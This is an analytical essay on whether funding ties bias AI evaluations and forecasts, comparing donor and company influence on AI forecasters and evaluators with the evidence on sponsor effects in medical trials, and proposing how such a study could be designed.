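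METR's two reviews of the research section are weaker evidence of how METR and Anthropic would handle a serious disagreement than of how they handle a minor one. In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or wording but agreed that the overall risk was low. Anthropic could respond by correcting a survey or rewriting a sentence. If METR had concluded that a model was too dangerous even for the company's own staff to use, Anthropic would have had to dispute the finding or give up a valuable product.

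METR's agreement may be correct, since the risk may well have been low, or it may reflect the gradual drift that Moore and colleagues described in auditors. The published reviews don't show which explanation is right, and comparing METR's 12 partnership reports with its three independent ones doesn't either, because the two sets covered different models.

A company could test whether its control over access biases risk assessments by giving the same internal evidence to two teams, one from an organisation that needs future access and one from an organisation that doesn't. Each team would write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. If the team that needed future access repeatedly found less risk, that would be evidence of bias. One disagreement wouldn't be enough, because competent teams can interpret the same evidence differently.

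## Do funders shape AI forecasts?

Forecasters depend less than evaluators on access to companies' models, but much of their funding comes from donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some critics suspect that this funding makes the forecasts more worrying. Others suspect the influence of AI companies, which have their own reasons to favor forecasts of rapid progress.

### Who pays the forecasters

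The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that collects forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its co-founders include Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper on moral seduction. Open Philanthropy has given FRI several grants. One grant of $1.07 million over two years pays for a panel that forecasts AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

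Metaculus runs a website where a large online community predicts events and builds a record of accuracy. It announced its first large grant from Open Philanthropy in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good* (Gaia, 2022). Open Philanthropy said it wanted better tools for planning against dangers such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records another $3 million, followed by $2.75 million in April 2024.

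These grants paid for a platform whose users make the predictions. By September 2022, users had made more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions, so a donor who wanted higher estimates of AI risk could not get them just by pressuring the staff. A donor could more easily influence which subjects the platform covers. About six weeks after announcing the $5.5 million grant, Metaculus (2022) named AI as one of its four main areas, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and said it was building a team for AI forecasting. The timing is consistent with the grant influencing Metaculus's priorities, but Metaculus might have hired the team anyway.

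The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities. The project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. In September 2025 it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, is also an early investor in Anthropic. The project also has policy aims and has since published a scenario illustrating its recommendations to American policymakers.

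Open Philanthropy also employed forecasters. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system with effects as large as the industrial revolution's, and when that much would become affordable. Her central estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. When the funder and the forecaster are the same organisation, as they were here, no contract can make one independent of the other. Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team did this kind of research. The team no longer exists, according to Forethought, a research group that hopes to continue in the same spirit.

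### The case against the donors

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the most developed academic version of the charge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They treat people who work on catastrophic AI risk as an epistemic community, a group that shares beliefs and habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace the origins of three ideas that brought this community together: effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. They then examine how the community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the abstract for a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed argues that the community's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that nobody can properly evaluate the claims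 without understanding this.

Funders could shape AI forecasts without ever asking for a frightening number. People who already take the danger from AI seriously may go into the field, get grants from funders who agree with them, and read one another's forecasts. Funders would then be selecting forecasters who share their views, and those forecasters would tend to make correlated errors.

Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in detail and deliberately leave parallel communities aside. This method can show how a forecast spreads and gains authority, but without a comparison group it cannot show that forecasters with this funding give higher estimates than they would with other funding.

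Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's burdens but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is harsher. He maps the links between AI investors, charities, evaluators and AI companies, and gives the example of Page Hedley, a co-founder of FRI who has also worked for OpenAI and for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money came through a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. But it is hard to tell from his argument which way funding would bias forecasts. Money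 from AI investors might favour optimism and money from people afraid of extinction might favour alarm, but Tallinn belongs to both groups.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a complaint unrelated to alarm. It argues that forecasting still receives tens of millions of dollars a year because it has become part of the movement's culture, and that it should have lost this funding because it hasn't produced large results.

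### The case against the companies

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will soon be worth far more than they are now, so forecasts of rapid progress help them. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, adds that the industry benefits when people call many different technologies "AI". Until about 2022, he writes, "machine learning" meant what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" meant what they could not yet do. Now "AI" covers both, along with systems that are still fictional. He cites a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and decided he had to give up his email, because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. People who count spam filters as AI may find it easier to believe that AI could run the whole economy.

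Karpf shows who would benefit from exaggeration, which is a reason to check the forecasts and no evidence about how they turned out.

If worried donors and ambitious companies both distort forecasts of AI's abilities, both should push the predicted dates too early. A worried donor would presumably favour high estimates of risk, whereas a company would usually prefer low ones, though Leicht's point that alarming results also advertise a model's power makes the company's preference less certain.

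### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

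Some of the misses were large:

- Todd himself expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.
- Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It did so in April.
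- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The mathematics results allow a rough comparison with people outside the donors' circle. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median now looks decades too late, so underestimating AI progress extended well beyond forecasters with donor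 funding.

Todd isn't a neutral scorer. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has long supported and that published his March 2025 article arguing for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He has also sat on FRI's expert panel since August 2025. Critics had accused the article of falling for company hype, so he had a personal reason to find that the hype was justified. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. On the other hand, he reports his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and readers can check benchmark scores and revenue figures for themselves.

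A second check, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, had a less dramatic result. The median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the outcomes. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, and about 13 too low on a test of simple computer use. Epoch AI's main donor also funds FRI, but again the outcomes are public.

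This evidence does not seem to show that donors have led the field to predict AI abilities too early. *AI 2027* comes closest to supporting the charge, because progress has run at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

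The company leaders erred in the direction that suited them. They also knew about unreleased models, which may be why they came so close.

But eighteen months is a short test. Scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks all rose together, partly for the same reasons, so a forecaster who missed all three probably made one mistake rather than three. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last. If it had slowed, the same forecasts might have looked too fast, and it would have seemed that donors had biased them.

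### What accuracy cannot settle

A good record on AI's abilities says little about whether someone's estimate of the danger is biased. If a catastrophe requires very advanced AI, its probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI).

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of advanced AI this century at 90%. One thinks such AI would have a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.45% and 9%, a twentyfold difference, yet they would score the same on every question about benchmarks. They differ only on how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe, and a donor's outlook would have the most room to influence that judgment.

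Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. The first estimate implies a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of five years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 90.4% chance (0.98⁵). Five such years would therefore favour the first forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 120 years without a catastrophe to favour the first by 10 to 1.

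### Disagreement in the Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can yet score estimates of extinction risk, so another approach is to see whether people in a donor-supported study end up agreeing. The best-known case is FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its design. The organisers gave 59 questions about long-run dangers to 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

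The two sides still disagreed after the debates. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median specialist's was 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

Open Philanthropy then gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the write-up, even though half the participants had estimated a far lower extinction risk than the donor's priorities might suggest. It has also paid FRI $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI. These payments suggest that Open Philanthropy does not want only frightening forecasts.

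The superforecasters turned out to underestimate AI's progress more than the experts did, which counts somewhat against their low estimate of extinction risk. But if they had given advanced AI only half the probability they should have, correcting that would double their estimate to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the specialists'. Most of the gap would have to come from different views about what advanced AI would do.

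The disagreement rules out the simplest version of the charge, that everyone who takes the money arrives at the donor's answer. A shift that affected everyone would be harder to detect. If taking part in a study of existential risk doubled every participant's estimate, the medians without that effect would be 0.19% and 1.5%, and the specialists' median would still be about eight times as high. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to ask the same questions of similar people recruited by an organisation with different funding and no interest in catastrophes.

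### Which questions get a forecast

Open Philanthropy's forecasting team was administratively part of its Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, and some of the team's grants paid for answers to specific questions. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations* records $358,850 for defining and forecasting "tripwire" tests, which are meant to show when an AI system has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The forecasts may be honest, but a donor interested in hospital errors or wages would have funded different questions.

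Forecasters can also influence funders. Participants in the Persuasion Tournament expected models to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and thought that this would do little to resolve their disagreements about AI's effects. FRI was told that these results helped to inspire Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks. Some of the money from that call then went to forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant from the call for contests between language models and people. A small group of forecasters and grantmakers can thus influence which questions the others work on without anyone acting improperly.

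The agenda includes more than catastrophe, since FRI's expert panel also covers adoption and economic effects. But it may narrow because Coefficient Giving closed its separate Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. A proposal to forecast crop diseases, for example, would have to win a grant from a fund with other priorities.

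The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built tools for estimation and forecasting, shows how work outside those priorities can struggle to find funding. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* explains that two large donor funds took an interest in its field but closed fairly quickly, and that most funders in the movement now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. QURI had usually been asking for much less than $1 million a year. Other factors may have contributed to its winding down, but its tools evidently had too few backers outside one circle of donors.

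### Paying people who disagree

Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the ways the AI safety community spreads its ideas. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran one, the AI Worldviews Contest, to invite challenges to its own views. The contest asked for essays on how likely human-level AI was by 2043, and on how likely it was that, if such AI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Open Philanthropy's staff judged the essays by how much each one informed their thinking.

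The six winners shared $225,000, and most of them argued for later dates or lower risk. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to one arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap in AI's abilities. Another winner put the chance that AI systems would become deceptive by default below 1%.

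This is good evidence that the donor wanted to hear from people who disagreed with it. It is weaker evidence about the field it funds, because a prize is a single payment, while a grant can support a research group for years. A sceptic who won $50,000 still needed a job, and the main employers in AI forecasting relied on donors who were more worried about AI than the sceptic was.

Epoch AI had already employed people who disagreed with its donors. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had apologised for the FrontierMath secrecy, left with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Some people in AI safety were angry that charitable money had supported researchers who now wanted to speed up what the donors feared. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, took the move as near-confirmation that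 Epoch AI's research had been helping to develop more capable models.

The main donor, Coefficient Giving, kept funding Epoch AI after the three founders left. Epoch AI lists an $8.5 million grant from it in the same month, though the decision probably came before the departures. The 2026 grants are better evidence of continued support: $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing, and the $22.7 million in October. But the founders had been gone for at least eleven months by then, so the grants don't show whether Coefficient Giving would have been as generous if they had stayed and kept arguing for faster automation under Epoch AI's name.

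## Do sponsors change research findings, in medicine and in AI?

A case such as FrontierMath can show that a funder had the chance to influence a result, but not how often funders actually influence results. Medical researchers have looked for a sponsor effect in hundreds of published studies since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They can do this because most clinical trial reports name the funder, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine.

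The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

The team reported most of its results as relative risks, meaning the share of sponsored studies with some feature, such as a favourable result, divided by the share of other studies with that feature. If 50% of other studies favour a product, a relative risk of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored studies do.

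| Feature of the study | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Favourable result on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

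The gaps in effectiveness and conclusions are unlikely to be due to chance, though the team rated the quality of its evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a difference there.

Poor technique doesn't explain the gaps either. Sponsored and unsponsored studies did about equally well on the standard checks for how researchers assign patients to treatments, keep track of them and report the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias the standard checks could not explain. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026), which Lundh co-authored, still cites the 2017 review as evidence of the link.

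### How a sponsor can tilt a well-run trial

Sponsors can influence a study when they frame the question, design and run the trial, analyse the data, choose which results to report and write the conclusions, as Medical Xpress (2017) explained in its coverage of the review. An ordinary quality check does not detect several of these choices.

For example, a company can choose a comparator that favors its new drug. It can test the drug against a placebo or a weak older treatment, even though doctors want to know whether it beats the best one available. It can also set the dose of a rival drug so low that the rival looks ineffective, or so high that it looks unsafe.

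The choice of patients can matter as much. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996, researchers without a sponsor combined earlier trials and found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Both findings could be correct. Critics said that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's keenest advocates didn't expect it to help such people.

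Most trials measure several outcomes, so authors can also choose which to emphasise. The EXCEL trial compared bypass surgery with stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. The maker of the stents sponsored it. After five years, the trial showed no difference in its main outcome, a combination of deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the stent patients had died. According to Krejcikova and colleagues, the manuscript played down these deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. Money may not have been the only influence, because cardiologists, who insert stents, and surgeons, who perform bypasses, each had their own treatment to defend.

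Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published trial is sound. Suppose a new drug is exactly as good as its rival, and a company runs ten sound trials comparing the two. By chance, the new drug does slightly better in five and slightly worse in five. If the company publishes all five good results and only one of the bad ones, readers see six sound trials, with the new drug doing better in five of them.

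### Do companies just back likely winners?

There is an innocent explanation for at least part of the Cochrane result. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, by an estimate Oostrom cites, so companies have good reason to test drugs they already expect to work. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if nobody distorted anything.

Comparing success rates can't show whether sponsors influenced the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). Companies may have influenced the trials they fully controlled, or they may have shared the cost of their less promising ones. The sample also includes only highly cited trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations, which may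 be why both rates are so high.

Oostrom separated the two explanations by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Because both groups of trials compared the same drugs, the difference must come from how people ran, analysed or published the trials, or from chance.

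To reduce the role of chance, Oostrom assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The calculation for each drug subtracts its advantage in unsponsored trials from its advantage in sponsored ones. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on a placebo. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%. The estimated sponsor effect for paroxetine is therefore

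(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

Overall, the same drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. The effect was 83% in comparisons between industry-funded trials, probably because each company had a reason to skew the result in its own favor.

Oostrom also found that companies tested more effective drugs than governments and academics did, so the innocent explanation is partly right. But companies also chose weaker comparators, and the 49% gap remains between trials that compare the same two drugs.

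Unpublished trials seem to account for most of that gap. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of a set of registered antidepressant trials. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom did find, including them would remove about 90% of the sponsor effect, though this rough estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Measurable features of trial design, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, with a margin of error from −38% to 45%. The sponsor effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other transparency rules changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

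Research on other treatments shows a smaller effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared similar trials with different funding. It used a ratio that is below 1 if commercially funded trials exaggerate a treatment's benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, but its confidence interval, 0.85 to 1.06, included 1, so there was no clear effect.

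The result changed when the team separated the studies by what they had measured. In studies that recorded only whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). In studies that recorded whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). For example, if other trials found that a drug halved the odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.50), trials at high risk of influence would report about 0.44. This suggests that a funder's control over the work matters more than the payment, but the team asked for confirmation because the result conflicted with earlier research.

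An overlapping team is running a larger project, COMFIT, with data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. Even in medicine, 35% of the trials in the database did not report who funded them.

These ratios don't necessarily contradict the Cochrane figure of 1.27. Cochrane counted favourable results across trials of many different products, while the later studies measured the size of the benefit in similar trials. Much of the gap Cochrane found may come from companies' choices of drugs and comparators, and comparing similar trials removes some of that effect.

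### When the sponsor wants an accurate answer

Sponsors don't always gain from a flattering result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without company funding found larger benefits. This may be because a company can lose money if misleading animal results guide its decision to pay for human trials. But favourable conclusions were more common in the company-funded studies (18 of 19) than in the others (21 of 28).

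AI companies have similarly mixed motives. A company wants an accurate result when it uses a private test to choose between two versions of a model, but it would prefer a high score when it publishes the result to attract customers.

Medicine offers much less evidence about donors and governments. Most of these studies compare company funding with all other funding, so governments, universities and foundations form the baseline. If a ministry or foundation also biased results, the comparison would not reveal it. Oostrom left out academic and government incentives because they are hard to link to one drug in a trial.

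Krejcikova and colleagues reviewed research on non-financial interests, such as attachment to a theory or a political belief. They found only a few observational studies, which other researchers had rarely repeated. A donor's fear of an AI catastrophe is more like these interests than like a drug company's financial interest, so the figure of 1.27 is a poor guide to how much that donor's money might change findings.

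### Ties between AI researchers and technology companies

Most statistical work on industry influence in AI counts researchers' ties to companies without comparing their findings. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) likened large technology companies' influence on AI research to the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the study found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it covered had at some point received money or awards from big technology companies or worked for them. Of the papers it examined on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals, 59% had at least one author with such ties. These figures are more than six years old.

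In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences than at workshops. Fewer than 3% of the papers came entirely from company staff, so most of the company ties were collaborations with academics.

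*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The figure for companies is lower than Bosten and Kleinberg's partly because company employees can write papers without acknowledging a grant. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This doesn't show that the funding changed the papers' results, because good work, famous authors or expensive equipment could all attract citations.

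Disclosure is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues examined a policy article by 17 researchers arguing that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before making highly committal policy. Five of them, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI businesses, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers needed to know about these affiliations, but they don't show that the five changed the article's argument, which the 12 other researchers also signed.

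### Has anyone measured a sponsor effect in AI?

No published study seems to have compared the findings of AI evaluations by who paid for them. Some research compares results in other ways, and it shows that the mechanisms through which sponsors influence medical findings could also operate in AI.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The database records whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, which doesn't establish who paid for the evaluation. A difference between scores also doesn't by itself show which was too high, as with the two FrontierMath scores for o3.

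Comparisons with rival products are a problem in AI as well. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, only eight compared the model with rivals that had all been rerun under the same conditions. Another 22 used some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. A developer that tunes the test setup for its own model and copies a rival's old score could gain an advantage, much like a drug company that tests its drug against a poor dose of a rival's. Sometimes copying is unavoidable because the developer can't run the other model.

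AI developers can also report results selectively. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Their scores depend on the wording of the instructions, and most models' published scores were above their median score across many plausible wordings. Developers may have reported results from the wording that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Meta had a similar opportunity with its 27 private variants on Arena.

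These studies show that developers' choices can raise scores. To measure a sponsor effect, researchers would also have to show that evaluators with a financial tie to the developer make such choices more often, or with larger effects, than evaluators without one.

### How many evaluations would a study need?

The size of the Cochrane effect gives a rough idea of how much data an AI study would need. If 60% of evaluations were favourable to the developer when the evaluator had no sponsor tie, the Cochrane relative risk of 1.27 would make 76.2% favourable when the evaluator had one. The 60% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true figure.

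Let p₁ be the first proportion and p₂ the second. The number of evaluations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these proportions,

n = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.181) / 0.162² ≈ 126.

The study would therefore need about 252 evaluations in total. The system cards mapped in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contain roughly 166 by third parties. If these split evenly, with 83 in each group, the study's power would be about 62%. An uneven split would lower the power further, to about 52% if only 40 of the 166 had a sponsor tie.

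The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of untied evaluations are favourable. The study would need about 330 evaluations in each group if the share were 40%, but only about 45 if it were 75%, in which case the existing evaluations might seem to be enough.

But the formula treats every evaluation as independent, while the real ones come from a few organisations that reuse their own methods and staff. If N evaluations come in equal clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between evaluations in the same cluster, they are worth about

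N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones when each organisation's evaluations all have the same funding status. Suppose eight organisations produced the 166 evaluations in equal numbers, with a correlation of 0.1. The evaluations would then be worth about 56 independent ones, or 28 in each group, and the power would fall to about 26%. The eight organisations and the correlation are illustrative.

A larger sample also wouldn't separate the effect of funding from other differences between evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies and Apollo Research takes fees from them, but they also specialise in different risks. If Apollo's findings were more favourable to developers, the reason could be its fees, its methods or the models' behaviour on the risks it tests. SecureBio is more useful because it discloses which of its engagements are paid. A researcher could compare its paid and unpaid work,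 though the two may involve different kinds of tests.

### Why a lack of proof is weak evidence

Nobody has shown that sponsors change the findings of AI evaluations in general, but nobody seems to have run a study that could show it. A small study that found no effect would be only weak evidence that there is none. With 26% power, it would miss a real effect 74% of the time, and if there were no effect, it would correctly find none 95% of the time. A null result would therefore favour the view that there is no effect by only 1.3 to 1 (0.95/0.74). With 80% power, the ratio would be almost 5 to 1 (0.95/0.20).

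*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 178 hand surgery trials and reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. There may be no such relationship in hand surgery, or 178 trials may have been too few to detect one.

A small study that did find an effect would call for similar caution. With the equivalent of 28 independent evaluations in each group, the estimated relative risk would be statistically significant only if it were about 1.4 or higher. If the true relative risk were 1.27, every significant finding of bias would therefore overstate it.

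### What a better study would record

To apply Oostrom's method to AI, researchers would compare the scores that evaluators with and without a sponsor tie give the same models on the same benchmark. Suppose an evaluator paid by company A gives A's model 70% and a rival's model 60%, while an evaluator with no sponsor tie gives them 66% and 62%. The estimated sponsor effect is (70 − 60) − (66 − 62) = 6 percentage points. A single difference could be due to chance, so the researchers would need many pairs of models and several evaluators.

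Sponsored findings are easier to check in AI than in medicine, because repeating a benchmark costs far less than a $35 million trial. Researchers could ask evaluators who aren't paid by the companies to rerun company-funded tests, as long as the same version of each model was still available. This would work much less well for risk assessments of unreleased models, because evaluators need the company's permission to test them.

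For each evaluation, the study should record:

- who paid, how much, and what the developer supplied for free
- whether the developer could approve, cut or delay publication
- the exact model version, prompts, software, number of attempts and computing power
- every test the evaluator planned, including those it abandoned or didn't publish

The second item matters because Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues found exaggerated benefits in trials that funders could influence, but not in studies of funding alone. Dave and colleagues note that third-party evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions covering model access, payments that depend on results, and recusal. Recording whether each evaluation met these conditions would show whether they make a difference.

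Unpublished tests may be the most important item on the list, because they seem to explain much of Oostrom's gap. System cards may omit them, since companies choose which outside evaluations to cite. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that third-party assessment is voluntary for developers, so even a complete record of tests would leave out those that a company refused to allow.

The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as favourable. A high score on a mathematics benchmark clearly suits the developer. A finding that a model is good at hacking might delay its release or help the developer advertise its ability, so hacking tests need a separate analysis. People who don't know who funded each study should classify its results and conclusions separately, since Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies.

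The study should have separate categories for donor and government money, so that it can test their effects too. The natural prediction is that evaluations funded by a donor worried about catastrophe find more danger than other evaluations of the same model. A state institute whose government wants its own AI industry to succeed might judge domestic models more leniently than foreign ones.

No single evaluator has enough data for this, but several could pool theirs. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, describes how COMFIT's organisers asked other research teams to share their datasets. The data came from 17 earlier studies, seven of which had recorded who funded the trials but had never published an analysis of that funding. Including these seven reduced the risk that the pooled data would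 come only from teams with striking results. AI evaluators could share their unpublished results in the same way, but many would first need permission from the companies whose models they had tested.

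## How do AI evaluators' conflict rules compare with medicine's?

Medical journals, governments and professional societies have written rules against many of the ways sponsors can influence research. Most of these rules allow company money but require researchers to disclose it, or limit what people with a conflict of interest may decide. AI evaluators published their first common standard in December 2025, and critics have already compared it with medicine's rules.

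### What medicine's rules are meant to stop

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a disclosure form that many journals use. Authors name whoever supported the study and list other relevant payments, shares and positions from the previous 36 months. Without this look-back period, an author could end a consultancy a week before submitting and truthfully report no current tie. The period varies between journals, and the general science journal *PNAS* uses 48 months, as Bak-Coleman notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

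Researchers who receive money from the US Public Health Service must also report their interests to their employer. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires them to take training on this duty, which covers foreign and domestic interests. ETR's *financial conflict of interest policy* extends the duty to the interests of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child.

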